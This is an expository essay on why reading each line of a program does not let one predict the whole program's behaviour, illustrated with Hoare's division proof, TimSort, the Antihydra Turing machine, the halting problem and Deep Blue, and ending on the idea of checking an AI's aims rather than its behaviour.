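# Reading a program's code versus predicting what the whole program will do

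## Reading a program and predicting what it will do

A computer program is a text made up of instructions, written in a language that people can read. A machine carries out the instructions, often billions a second. The text stays the same while the program runs, but the contents of the machine's memory change. Those changes determine whether a payroll program calculates the right pay or a lift stops at the right floor, and a reader has to work them out from the text.

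A program has *local inspectability* if a person can read any single part of it and correctly say what that part does. It has *global predictability* if a person can say, before running it, what the whole program will do or will never do. Local inspectability doesn't guarantee global predictability, even though the whole program consists only of its parts.

The computer scientist Hoare wrote in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) that one can, in principle, deduce every consequence of running a program from its text alone. But someone has to carry out the deduction. The mathematician Turing (1950) admitted that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He blamed the view that machines cannot surprise anyone on the false assumption that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact.

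The question interests people who think about AI safety because some of them hoped that a hand-written AI would be safer than a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a mass of learned numbers from which a reader can tell very little. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the common view that AI built from logical rules is easier to inspect and so to verify, but questioned whether this would still be true at 100,000 rules. The software engineer Parnas had already written in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that the behaviour of such rule-based programs was poorly understood and hard to predict, because their makers tended to add a new rule whenever the old ones failed on some case.

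### Exact, property and outcome prediction

How predictable a program is depends on what one wants to foretell. Hoare's paper contains a small program that divides a whole number x by a whole number y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y <= r do
    r := r - y;  q := q + 1
```

The sign `:=` stores a value under a name, and the machine repeats the indented line while y is no bigger than r. If x is 17 and y is 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, while q rises from 0 to 3, and then the loop stops. *Exact prediction* means predicting the particular output or action in a given situation, such as saying in advance that the answer here will be 3, remainder 2.

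*Property prediction* means predicting that something will be true of every run. Hoare proved, without running this program, that whenever it finishes, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y, whatever x and y are. The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that stays true in every state the program can reach. Here the statement is that x = r + y × q whenever the machine is about to test the loop's condition. At the start r is x and q is 0, so the equation holds. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Since (r − y) + y × (q + 1) equals r + y × q, the equation still holds after any number of passes. The loop can stop only when y <= r is false, so r is then smaller than y.

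Hoare's theorem covers only runs that finish, as he said plainly. It remains true when y is 0, even though each pass then subtracts nothing from r and the loop runs forever. Guaranteeing an answer requires a *precondition*, something that must be true before the program starts. Here, y must be greater than zero. The input that prevents this loop from ending is easy to spot. Each step of Antihydra, a six-state program, is just as easy to follow, but nobody has been able to prove whether it ever stops.

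*Outcome prediction* means predicting a program's end result without predicting its steps. For example, a spectator may be confident that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict any of its moves. This confidence usually comes from the program's track record and rarely extends to every possible run.

Someone can predict some things about a program's behaviour without being able to predict others, and without reading its code. Turing once set up a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a new number. But someone who had never seen the code could still have predicted that the program would quickly give a sixteen-figure answer. Turing also expected that the teacher of a learning machine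 would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

Programmers routinely rely on sorting programs without reading them. De Gouw and de Boer, who studied the sorting routine TimSort at the Dutch research institute CWI, estimate that billions of computers, phones and cloud services use it. Tim Peters wrote it for Python in 2002. A programmer who wants customers in alphabetical order relies on a *specification*, a statement of what a part or system must do, separate from how it does it. For sorting, the specification is roughly that the same items come back, in order. This takes a minute to learn and is enough to predict the result for any list.

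### Why states multiply

A program's *state* is the values of everything it is storing at one moment. In the division program, this means the values of x, y, r and q, and the machine's current place in the text. What a line does depends on the state when it runs. For example, `r := r - y` reduces r in most runs but leaves it unchanged when y is 0. So a reader who understands every line still needs to work out which states each line will run in.

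Even a few variables can hold a great many combinations of values. A 32-bit variable stores 32 digits, each a zero or a one, so it can take 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion. Any value of one variable can occur with any value of another, so two such variables have 2^32 × 2^32, or 2^64, combinations. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal System Modeling*, a university lecture, extends the calculation to three variables, which give 2^96 combinations, and to a list of ten, which gives (2^32)^10, or 2^320, roughly a 2 followed by 96 zeros. A machine that checked a billion billion combinations every second would need some 7 × 10^70 years to check them all, and an eleventh variable would make it take four billion times as long. This growth is usually called the state explosion problem (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, 2012). A real program will never reach most of the combinations, but finding out which ones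 it can reach is a large part of predicting what it will do.

Testing has the same limit, even for surprisingly small systems. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be correct. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal errors but can never show that none remain, and that the only hope was to use the mechanism's internal structure.

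Engineers can test a bridge at a handful of loads and trust it at the loads in between because small changes in the load produce small changes in the bridge. Parnas pointed out that the same is not true of software, where changing an input by one can send the machine down a different branch of the program. Computer hardware also has a huge number of states, but unlike most programs, it consists mostly of many copies of small circuits, and its makers can test each small circuit completely.

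A recent contest shows how far reading falls short when a program is long. AI coding agents had to translate NetHack, a dungeon game of 442,901 lines, into JavaScript. *Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) compares two of the entries at a moment when a pony bites a zombie and destroys it. Both drew exactly the same screens as the original game. As in the original, one entry subtracted the damage from the zombie's hit points, found none left, removed the zombie and raised the pony's maximum hit points from 7 to 8. The other had a special case for saddled ponies that printed the right message and deleted the zombie without reducing its two hit points or raising the pony's maximum. Any later fight that depended on the pony's eighth hit point could therefore go differently. Bau easily rejected this code once he found it, but it was hard to find among about 130,000 lines. He wrote of such programs that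 "every individual line can be read, but the whole program cannot."

### Two correct functions that fail together

Size is only part of the trouble. Two short pieces of code can each be right and go wrong when somebody joins them. Consider an automatic brake with two *functions*, named pieces of program that take in values and give back a result:

```
def stopping_distance(speed, braking):
    # speed in metres per second, braking in metres per second squared
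    # gives the distance needed to stop, in metres
    return speed * speed / (2 * braking)

def must_brake(gap, needed):
    # gap and needed are distances in feet
    # gives True when it is time to brake
    return gap <= needed
```

The formula in `stopping_distance` is the standard one from physics. At 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow the vehicle by 7.5 metres per second every second, it gives 900 / 15 = 60 metres. The comparison in `must_brake` is also correct, because it triggers braking once the gap to the obstacle is no longer than the distance needed. But if a programmer passes the result of `stopping_distance` to `must_brake` along with a gap that a sensor measures in feet, the program brakes too late. The vehicle needs 60 metres, or 197 feet, to stop, but the program doesn't brake until the gap is 60 feet, or 18 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 25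 metres per second.

Testing either function by itself would find nothing, because neither contains an error. The computer would not report an error either, since both functions use plain numbers. Hoare's rule for joining two pieces of program shows exactly where the fault is. If the first piece guarantees a result that is identical to the precondition of the second, then running them in order produces the result that the second guarantees. Here the first function guarantees a distance in metres but the second requires a distance in feet, so the rule does not apply and an attempted proof would fail at the step that joins them.

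A *composable property* is one that a whole has whenever all its parts have it. "Never writes to the disk" is composable, because a program can't write to the disk if none of its parts do. "Correct by its own description" isn't, because every part can match its description while the whole program fails to match its own. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components has a chance p of being correct, the whole program's chance is something like p^N, so a thousand components at 99.9 per cent each give about 37 per cent for the whole. This well-known estimate looks optimistic, because a program can fail even when p equals 1, as the brake does.

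In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft because of an error of this kind. The Mars Climate Orbiter fired its thrusters periodically during its flight to Mars, and a program on the ground wrote the effect of each firing to a file used by the navigators' trajectory models. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the program wrote pound-seconds where the interface documents required newton-seconds, so the figures were too small by a factor of 4.45. The errors built up over nine months. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars, but a later calculation with corrected figures put it at 57 kilometres, below the 80-kilometre minimum the craft could survive. The written requirement was right, and the navigators assumed that the file met it. The board listed the project's inadequate checks of the ground software among the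 contributing causes.

### Trusting a statement about the rest

Programmers mainly deal with this by arranging a program so that nobody needs to hold all of it in mind. They divide it into *modules*, each with a stated *interface*, which is the only part of the module that the rest of the system can see and rely on. For `stopping_distance`, the interface consists of its name, the two numbers it takes, the number it returns and the units of all three. Its specification gives the relation between these numbers, and its precondition is that the braking figure be greater than zero. The edge of the module is then an *abstraction boundary*, which means that someone outside the module can reason from the interface alone and ignore what is behind it.

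Dijkstra compared this to using a theorem without going through its proof again. Hoare meant the comparison almost literally. In his account, once someone has proved that a routine meets its specification, the proof of any program that uses the routine can include that result as a step. A programmer may also replace the routine with another that meets the same specification and leave the rest as it is.

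Modules can greatly reduce the number of cases a reader must consider. For example, a module might hold ten 32-bit variables but expose only a yes or a no to the code outside it. Someone reasoning about that code then has to consider two cases instead of 2^320, provided that the specification is correct about when each answer occurs. Modules, interfaces, specifications, preconditions and invariants all let a reader study one part of a program and trust a statement about the rest, without reading everything.

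The statement has to be true, though, and TimSort shows how easily capable people get one wrong. TimSort finds stretches of a list that are already in order, records their lengths, and merges the stretches until one remains. The intended invariant was that each recorded length is greater than the sum of the next two. Lengths that obey this grow so fast from the end of the record to the start that even a vast list needs only a small record, so the programmers reserved little space for it. To maintain the invariant, the code checked the last three lengths after each change.

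Checking only the last three lengths was not enough. For example, a record of 120, 80, 25 and 20 obeys the rule. When a stretch of 30 arrives, the routine merges the 25 with the 20, because 25 is less than 20 + 30, and the record becomes 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three lengths now pass, because 80 is more than 45 + 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, and the routine does not check that far back. With enough such violations, the record overflows and the program crashes. According to CWI, this takes a large input in a particular order, and an earlier attempt to fix the fault was itself incorrect.

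De Gouw and de Boer describe how their group found the fault while attempting *formal verification* of the Java version. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a program meets its specification. The group could not complete the proof until they changed the code to check four lengths. The finished proof took more than two million steps of inference, thousands of them by hand. Schmitt and Ulbrich, in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, then examined Java's other standard sorting routine. They found that it sorts correctly, but that an invariant its programmers had written into the source code is false.

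## Antihydra: a six-state program whose future nobody can prove

Antihydra has only twelve instructions, but nobody knows yet whether it ever stops. Its length can't explain this, though length might explain the false invariant in TimSort, which runs to hundreds of lines.

Antihydra is a *Turing machine*, a very simple kind of computer that Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head positioned over one of them. It also has a short list of rules and follows one rule at a time. For either digit in the current cell, the rule gives the digit to write there, the direction in which to move the head by one cell, and the rule to follow next. Given enough time and tape, some Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary program can. Antihydra starts with rule A on a tape full of 0s:

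| Rule | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, use B | write 1, go right, use A |
| B | write 0, go left, use C | write 1, go left, use E |
| C | write 1, go left, use D | write 1, go left, use C |
| D | write 1, go left, use A | write 0, go left, use B |
| E | write 1, go left, use F | write 1, go right, use E |
| F | stop | write 0, go right, use A |

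Researchers usually call these rules "states", so Antihydra is called a six-state machine. The science writer Brubaker calls them rules in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*. This avoids confusion with a program's state in the wider sense, which for a Turing machine means the whole tape, the head's position and the current rule.

### The same program as a loop

After 11 steps the tape holds four 1s in a row. From then on, the machine keeps returning to one arrangement: a left block of 1s, which may be empty, then a single 0, then a right block of 1s. Between returns, the head sweeps back and forth, and each sweep replaces two 1s of the right block with three, so the block grows by about half. If the right block's length was even before it grew, the left block gains two 1s. If it was odd, the left block loses one 1, or the machine stops if the left block is empty.

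BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, a page by the online community that studies such machines, contains a proof of this and an equivalent program:

```
h = 8
c = 0
while c != -1:
    if h % 2 == 0:       # h is even
        c = c + 2
    else:                # h is odd
        c = c - 1
    h = h + h // 2       # add half of h, rounded down
```

Here c is the length of the left block, and h is four more than the length of the right block. The first seven passes go like this:

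| Pass | h | Even or odd | New c | New h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | even | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 6 | 27 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 5 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 7 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | even | 9 | 90 |
| 7 | 90 | even | 11 | 135 |

These seven passes correspond to 10,922 steps of the Turing machine. Exact prediction is easy here, since anyone can find the thousandth value of h by running the loop a thousand times. Some properties are also easy to predict, such as that h never shrinks. But nobody can prove that c never reaches −1.

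### Why it almost certainly runs forever

The loop stops only if, at some point, h has been odd more than twice as often as even. The rule for h doesn't seem to favour odd numbers, so c is comparable to the score in a coin-tossing game where heads adds two points and tails subtracts one.

Let r be the chance that the score ever falls one point below its present level. Half the time, this happens on the next toss. Otherwise, the score rises by two and then has to fall by three, one point at a time, which has a chance of r³. So r = 1/2 + r³/2, and the solution that fits is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A score of c has to fall by c + 1 points to reach −1, so the chance that it ever does is r^(c+1).

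At the start, when c is 0, this gives a 62 per cent chance of stopping. After the seven passes above, c is 11 and the chance is about 0.3 per cent. According to BusyBeaverWiki, researchers have simulated 2^38 passes, about 275 billion, and c was then above 2^37, about 137 billion. The chance of c ever falling from there to −1 is less than 2.9 × 10^−28,723,042,565. The mathematician John Conway called statements like "Antihydra never stops" *probviously* true, meaning that they look obvious from a probability argument but nobody has proved them.

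The calculation is about coins, though, and h involves no chance. It takes one fixed sequence of values, which might contain a huge run of odd numbers for some reason nobody has noticed. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that a bad probabilistic model can give a 100 per cent chance of stopping for a machine that provably never stops.

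Observing the program for longer doesn't settle whether it will stop either. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini model that guesses a machine's overall rules from a record of its run and then tries to prove them. In the paper's Antihydra example, the first guess fits every recorded step but leaves out the case in which the machine stops, because that case never came up. The system found the missing case only when it could start the machine from arrangements it chose.

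A proof would require some result about when h is odd. After n passes, h − 1 equals K × 1.5^n rounded down, where K is a fixed number. h is odd when h − 1 is even, which happens exactly when the fractional part of (K/2) × 1.5^n is below one half. Mathematicians know very little about how these fractional parts are distributed between 0 and 1. Kurt Mahler asked whether there is any positive number whose products with 1, 1.5, 1.5² and so on all have fractional parts below one half, and that question has been open for decades.

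Antihydra also resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Researchers have checked this for every starting number up to at least 2 billion trillion, but nobody has proved it. Brubaker corrects a popular claim that Antihydra encodes the Collatz conjecture. As far as anyone knows, solving one problem would not solve the other. Antihydra is closer to the variant that multiplies odd numbers by 5 instead of 3. Starting from 7, the numbers in that variant seem to grow forever, but nobody can prove that they do. Running a sequence can in principle show that it reaches its end, but not that it never will.

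A contributor known as mxdys noticed Antihydra's erratic behaviour in June 2024 while working through the unsettled six-state machines. Nobody had designed it to be difficult. Michel (2013), in *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition*, found that Collatz-like behaviour such as Antihydra's seems to be the rule among the small machines that run longest before stopping.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

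Conway proved in 1972 that no general method can decide, for a broad class of Collatz-like rules, whether a given starting number ever leads to 1. An older and wider result, which goes back to Turing's work of 1936, concerns the *halting problem* of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. No method can decide this correctly for every program and every input.

Suppose that someone has written the method as a function, `halts(program, input)`, which returns True or False. Then anyone can write this:

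```
def contrary(text):
    if halts(text, text):
        while True: pass     # run forever
    else:
        return               # stop at once
```

The function `contrary` takes the text of a program, uses `halts` to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` is given its own text, it runs forever if `halts` returns True and stops at once if `halts` returns False, so `halts` is wrong either way. Therefore, no version of `halts` can be right about every program.

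Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each square records whether the row's program stops when given the column's text. The diagonal consists of the squares where a program is given its own text. Since `contrary` differs from every row at that row's diagonal square, it can't be any of the programs in the table, even though the table should include every program.

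In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended the result to almost every other question about what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. *Rice's theorem* covers any property that depends only on what a program computes. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no general method can decide which programs have it.

To see how the proof works, suppose a tool could always tell whether a program sorts lists correctly. We could then use it to find out whether a program P stops. We would write a new program that runs P, throws away its result and then sorts its own input with a routine that is known to work. The new program sorts correctly if P stops and never returns anything if P doesn't, so checking it with the tool would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other properties. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about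 a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines. It also doesn't cover whether a program stops within 100 steps, which anyone can find out by running it for that long.

### Deciding every five-state machine

Both theorems rule out a method that is always right and always gives an answer, but they allow one that is always right and sometimes returns "unknown". Work on the Busy Beaver numbers has shown that such methods can determine whether many programs halt.

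In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping, counting only machines that start on a tape full of 0s and eventually stop. Anyone who knew S(n) could find out whether an n-state machine ever stops from such a tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. A program that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. But this doesn't rule out finding S(n) for a particular n. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that S(5) is 47,176,870.

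To do so, they had to show that every five-state machine either never stops or stops within that many steps. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a table of five rules. The team built each table as the machine ran, adding an instruction only when the machine first needed it. This way, they didn't have to separately check machines that differ only in unused instructions or in the names of their rules, which left 181,385,789 machines.

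The team then ran each machine through a series of *deciders*, programs that always finish and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". The simplest one runs the machine for a limited number of steps and looks for a loop. If the machine and its tape return to exactly the same state, or the machine keeps repeating a pattern while drifting along the tape, it will run forever. This decider settled about 97 per cent of the machines, including almost all of those that stop.

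Four more deciders settled another 6,011,759 machines using invariants. Each looks for a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no state in which the machine stops, and is closed, meaning that one step from any state in the set leads to a state in the set. If such a set exists, the machine can never leave it and so never stops. Deciders usually look for a set that also includes states the machine never reaches, because a simple description of a larger set is easier to check than an exact description of only the states the machine reaches.

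A further 183 machines stopped after long runs, and 24 behaved like machines the team had already settled. The remaining 13 needed individual proofs that they never stop. One of these runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters a loop. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole argument.

### Why six states are harder

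Some six-state machines stop only after an enormous number of steps. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, the computer scientist Aaronson reports that mxdys found one in 2025 that runs for more than 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on, with ten million 10s, and soon found another that runs for far longer. The five-state record holder multiplies a number by about 5/3 in each round and stops when dividing it by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, which happens after 15 rounds. In a comment on the post, the Busy Beaver researcher Shawn Ligocki explains that the new six-state record holder also stops on a certain remainder, but builds a tower of powers in each round. Nobody can run such a machine to the end one step at a time, so researchers have to work out its overall rules and reason about those.

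The other reason is that some six-state machines, including Antihydra, are what researchers call *Cryptids*. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* defines these as machines that follow a fairly simple mathematical rule but whose halting depends on an unsolved problem presumed to be hard. Nobody can establish S(6) without settling whether every six-state Cryptid halts.

The list of undecided six-state machines has nevertheless shrunk quickly. BusyBeaverWiki records 1,326 on 30 December 2025, 999 on 31 August 2026 and 608 on 30 October 2026. The latest figure counts machines as one if they must either all halt or all run forever. Counted separately, there were 1,303, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. Some of the earlier reductions also came from finding that machines were equivalent.

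AI did much of the recent work. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research digest, *TMBR* (2026), reports that in August mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 machines, along with 32 other computer-checkable proofs. Its September 2026 edition names the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor in that month's jump in solved machines. Dos Santos and colleagues report that their system found and proved exact rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before. The rules are Collatz-like, so it is still unknown whether these machines stop.

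### Choosing programs that can be proved

Engineers can reasonably reply that the theorems of Turing and Rice are about methods that work for all programs, while an engineer needs to predict only one program and can choose which one to write. Neither theorem implies that any particular program is beyond proof. For example, in 1965 James Randels described a machine that would stop only if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Nobody knew whether it would stop until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994, which showed that the machine runs forever. Someone may also find a proof that settles whether Antihydra stops.

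BusyBeaverWiki lists a 215-state machine that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms. Dos Santos and colleagues consider it speculative whether any six-state Cryptid comes near this limit on what the axioms can prove.

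Few engineers would need to write a loop like Antihydra's, in which c goes up and down with no obvious pattern. They can usually write loops in which some quantity shrinks on every pass and can't shrink forever. In Hoare's division program, r falls by y on each pass and never goes below zero, so the loop must end if y is greater than zero.

A programming language can also enforce this. In a *total language*, every program that the language accepts is certain to finish. One way to achieve this is to allow only *bounded loops*, where the number of passes is fixed before the loop begins. Division then looks like this:

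```
r := x;  q := 0;
repeat x times:
    if y <= r then r := r - y;  q := q + 1
```

The machine carries out both assignments only when the condition holds. If y is at least 1, x passes are always enough. For 17 divided by 5, the first three passes do the division and the other 14 change nothing. If y is 0, the program now stops, whereas Hoare's would run forever. But it stops with r equal to x, which is not smaller than y, so the result still breaks the specification. The programmer still has to make sure that the result is right, because the language guarantees only that the program ends.

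Antihydra shows how much a total language can leave open. This function uses only a bounded loop:

```
def stopped_within(n):
    h = 8
    c = 0
    for i in range(n):       # at most n passes
        if h % 2 == 0:
            c = c + 2
        else:
            c = c - 1
        if c == -1:
            return True
        h = h + h // 2
    return False
```

A program can run Antihydra for up to n steps, then return True if Antihydra has stopped and False otherwise. This program finishes for every n, but proving that it always returns False would require proving that Antihydra never stops. Anyone can wrap any other Turing machine in the same way, so no general method can decide whether a program always returns False, even for programs that always finish.

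Some useful programs also can't be written in a total language. An *interpreter* is a program that runs other programs from their text, and no total language that can handle text and add 1 can express its own interpreter. If it could, a programmer could write a function that runs any given program on that program's own text and adds 1 to the result. Applied to its own text, this function would have to return a number one greater than the number it returns. So some programs that always finish can't be written in the language. Programmers can get around this by limiting how many steps an interpreter runs, but then it sometimes stops before it has a result. Coq's language is total, and the loop decider in the S(5) proof works this way. It runs each machine up to a set limit and returns "unknown" if it has no answer by then.

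Real computers have finite memory, and a program with a fixed amount of memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state. In principle, one can always find out which, but there are usually far too many possible states to search in practice. After 2^38 passes, Antihydra's h alone takes up about 20 gigabytes.

The theorems show that any checking tool that never gives a wrong answer must fail to answer for some programs, however short and readable those programs are. As the engineers replied, this need not matter for a program whose author wrote it with a proof in mind, and researchers have completed such proofs for programs as large as an operating-system kernel. That doesn't help much when someone else chooses the program. The makers of a web browser, for instance, can't know which scripts its users will come across, so they can't prove in advance that each one will finish.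 Browsers instead let the user stop a script that has run too long.

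## Deep Blue: predicting the result without predicting the moves

The IBM engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue designed its program themselves and limited how far each search could go, so they knew the program would stop. They still couldn't predict its moves. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. None of its programmers could have found the moves that beat him, but they had good reasons to expect it to play well.

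### How the program chose a move

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, writes that chess programs follow a design Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program looks ahead through a tree of positions, in which each legal move by either side leads to a new position. A scoring rule gives each position at the ends of the tree a number, usually an estimate of how many pawns ahead or behind the program is.

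The program then carries these numbers back to the present position by a rule called *minimax*. When it is the program's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position it can move to. When it is the opponent's turn, a position is worth as little as the worst one for the program, because a good opponent will choose that. The whole rule fits in a few lines:

```
def value(position, depth, our_turn):
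    if depth == 0 or game_over(position):
        return score(position)
    values = [value(p, depth - 1, not our_turn)
              for p in next_positions(position)]
    if our_turn:
        return max(values)
    else:
        return min(values)
```

Here `depth` is the number of moves still to look ahead. The function calls itself on every position that one move can produce, reducing `depth` by one each time, until `depth` reaches zero or the game ends.

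Suppose that the program has three possible moves and the opponent has two replies to each:

| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −8 | −8 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| C | −0.5 | +2 | −0.5 |

Move A captures a pawn with the queen. If the opponent doesn't respond, the program is a pawn ahead. But the opponent can take the queen, which is worth about nine pawns, leaving the program eight pawns behind. Minimax therefore values A at −8. It values C at −0.5, because the opponent won't allow the +2 outcome. The program plays B because it has the highest minimax value.

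Suppose the program now looks one move further and finds that, after the opponent takes the queen, it can give checkmate, which scores +1,000. The other five scores stay the same. A is now worth +1, the lower of +1 and +1,000, so the program plays A. The rules haven't changed, but a person who applied them correctly and stopped after two moves would have predicted B.

A shortcut called *alpha-beta pruning* lets the program skip branches that can't affect its choice. Once it has calculated that B is worth +0.1 and that the first reply to C leads to a score of −0.5, it can skip the second reply, because C can't be worth more than −0.5. Hsu writes that this lets a program look roughly twice as far ahead if it examines good moves first.

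Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, controlled by 30 ordinary processors. Hsu gives its sustained speed as 200 million positions a second, or close to 40 billion for each move. His colleague Murray Campbell, interviewed in 2017 for Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, put the speed at 100 to 200 million positions a second, depending on the type of position. The search usually went about 12 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and reached about 40 where one side's moves largely forced the other's.

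### Readable rules, unpredictable moves

The team could inspect all of this. Machine learning was too primitive at the time to help much, Campbell said, so people wrote the rules for searching and scoring. They could also separately adjust how much each feature counted towards a position's score.

The programmers couldn't carry out the search themselves. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts a human player's speed at two positions a second. At that rate, examining 40 billion positions for a single move would take more than 600 years. The programmers also couldn't rely on their own feel for chess. Joseph Hoane, one of them, said in an interview for Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that any cheap commercial program could thrash him.

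Even a second Deep Blue could have failed to predict the first one's moves. In the same interview, which was about the 1996 version, Hsu said the machine might behave differently if the team restarted it with the same program, hardware and position, because its many processors searched in parallel. Explaining a move afterwards was also hard, because the machine had looked at some 20 billion positions and printed only the main line of play.

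Expert spectators sometimes couldn't predict Deep Blue's moves either. In the second game of the 1997 match, according to The Independent, everyone expected Deep Blue to threaten two pawns with its queen on move 36. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns and moved a bishop, which kept Kasparov's pieces shut in.

Some of Deep Blue's behavior was easy to predict. Grandmasters had helped the team choose a library of opening moves, so anyone with the library could foresee much of the start of a game. Campbell also said that the computer would never accept a draw, although its operators could accept one for it. That is a property prediction, which anyone can make without searching any positions.

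If a program could search every line to the end of the game, minimax would give perfect moves and need only scores of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. No machine can search chess that far, and minimax doesn't guarantee good play when the scores are only estimates. The team expected strong play mostly because of past results. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell recalled that people kept expecting chess programs to level off, at a rating of 2200, then 2400, then 2500. The ratings kept rising as the hardware got faster and the programs gradually improved.

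Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games in 1996, then lost the last two. For the rematch, the team roughly doubled Deep Blue's speed and made it recognise more patterns. Even so, Campbell thought a draw was the most likely result of the 1997 match, and he still expected one going into the final game. The team had grounds to predict that Deep Blue would play about as well as the world champion, but not that it would win.

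### Turing on surprise

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) quotes her, and Turing pointed out that she didn't write that it can "only" do what we know how to order. People sometimes also credit her with the view that a machine can never surprise us, but Turing called that a better variant of her objection, which he could answer directly.

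Turing answered that machines often surprised him. He added that people who expect a mind to see every consequence at once also come to think that there is no virtue in merely working consequences out. Deep Blue is a good counterexample, because it chose its moves by working out the consequences of the rules of chess and of its team's scoring rules, and this was enough to beat the world champion. More careful calculation might have spared Turing many of his surprises, but Deep Blue's programmers could never have finished the calculation needed to predict its moves.

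Turing expected a critic to reply that any surprise is due to a creative act in the surprised person's mind and is no credit to the machine. He thought that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine. But whoever deserves the credit, the programmers didn't know what the next move would be.

### From checking behaviour to checking aims

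In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky use Deep Blue to argue that a general AI will need a different kind of safety check from most machines. They begin with a toaster, whose designer imagines how bread will react to the heating element and designs for that. Putting cloth in the toaster may start a fire, because the designer didn't imagine cloth and the toaster contains no representation of its purpose.

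Deep Blue's programmers couldn't work like this, because they would have had to store a move for every position that might come up, and there are far too many. The stored moves would also have been no better than the programmers' own chess. So they gave up predicting the machine's local behaviour, such as its response to a particular attack on its king. They remained confident that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions, which is a non-local criterion because it concerns distant consequences.

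Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that the makers of a general AI will have to do the same. Such an AI would work in many fields and on problems its engineers had never imagined, so no list of good actions could cover everything it might do. The engineers would have to specify acceptable consequences instead, such as people not being harmed. This works only if the AI itself forecasts the consequences of its actions. Since engineers couldn't check its behaviour in every situation, they would have to verify "what the system is trying to do".

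The two compare this to an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly, or even whether it will flap its wings, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. They accept that this sounds bad, but find it hard to see what other guarantee there could be. They add that people would need a way to tell a trustworthy assurance from pure hope.

A bug in Deep Blue shows one way that checking a system's aims can fall short. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), drawing on Hsu's book about the project, reports that outside analysts disagreed over whether a mysterious move was weak or subtly strategic. The programmers eventually found that a bug had kept the machine from playing the move it had calculated to be best, and they didn't fix it until after the fourth game. Someone who had read the rules for searching and scoring would have correctly concluded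 that they were meant to find the best move, but would have missed the bug. The analysts couldn't catch it by watching either, because they couldn't predict the good moves and so couldn't reliably recognise a bad one. Engineers therefore need to check both what a system's aims are and whether its actions follow from them.

### Without a known goal or fixed rules

Chess also makes the non-local criterion unusually easy to write down. Campbell described chess as a well-defined game, with clear rules, moves and goals, in which the player has all the information. A short piece of code can check whether a position is checkmate.

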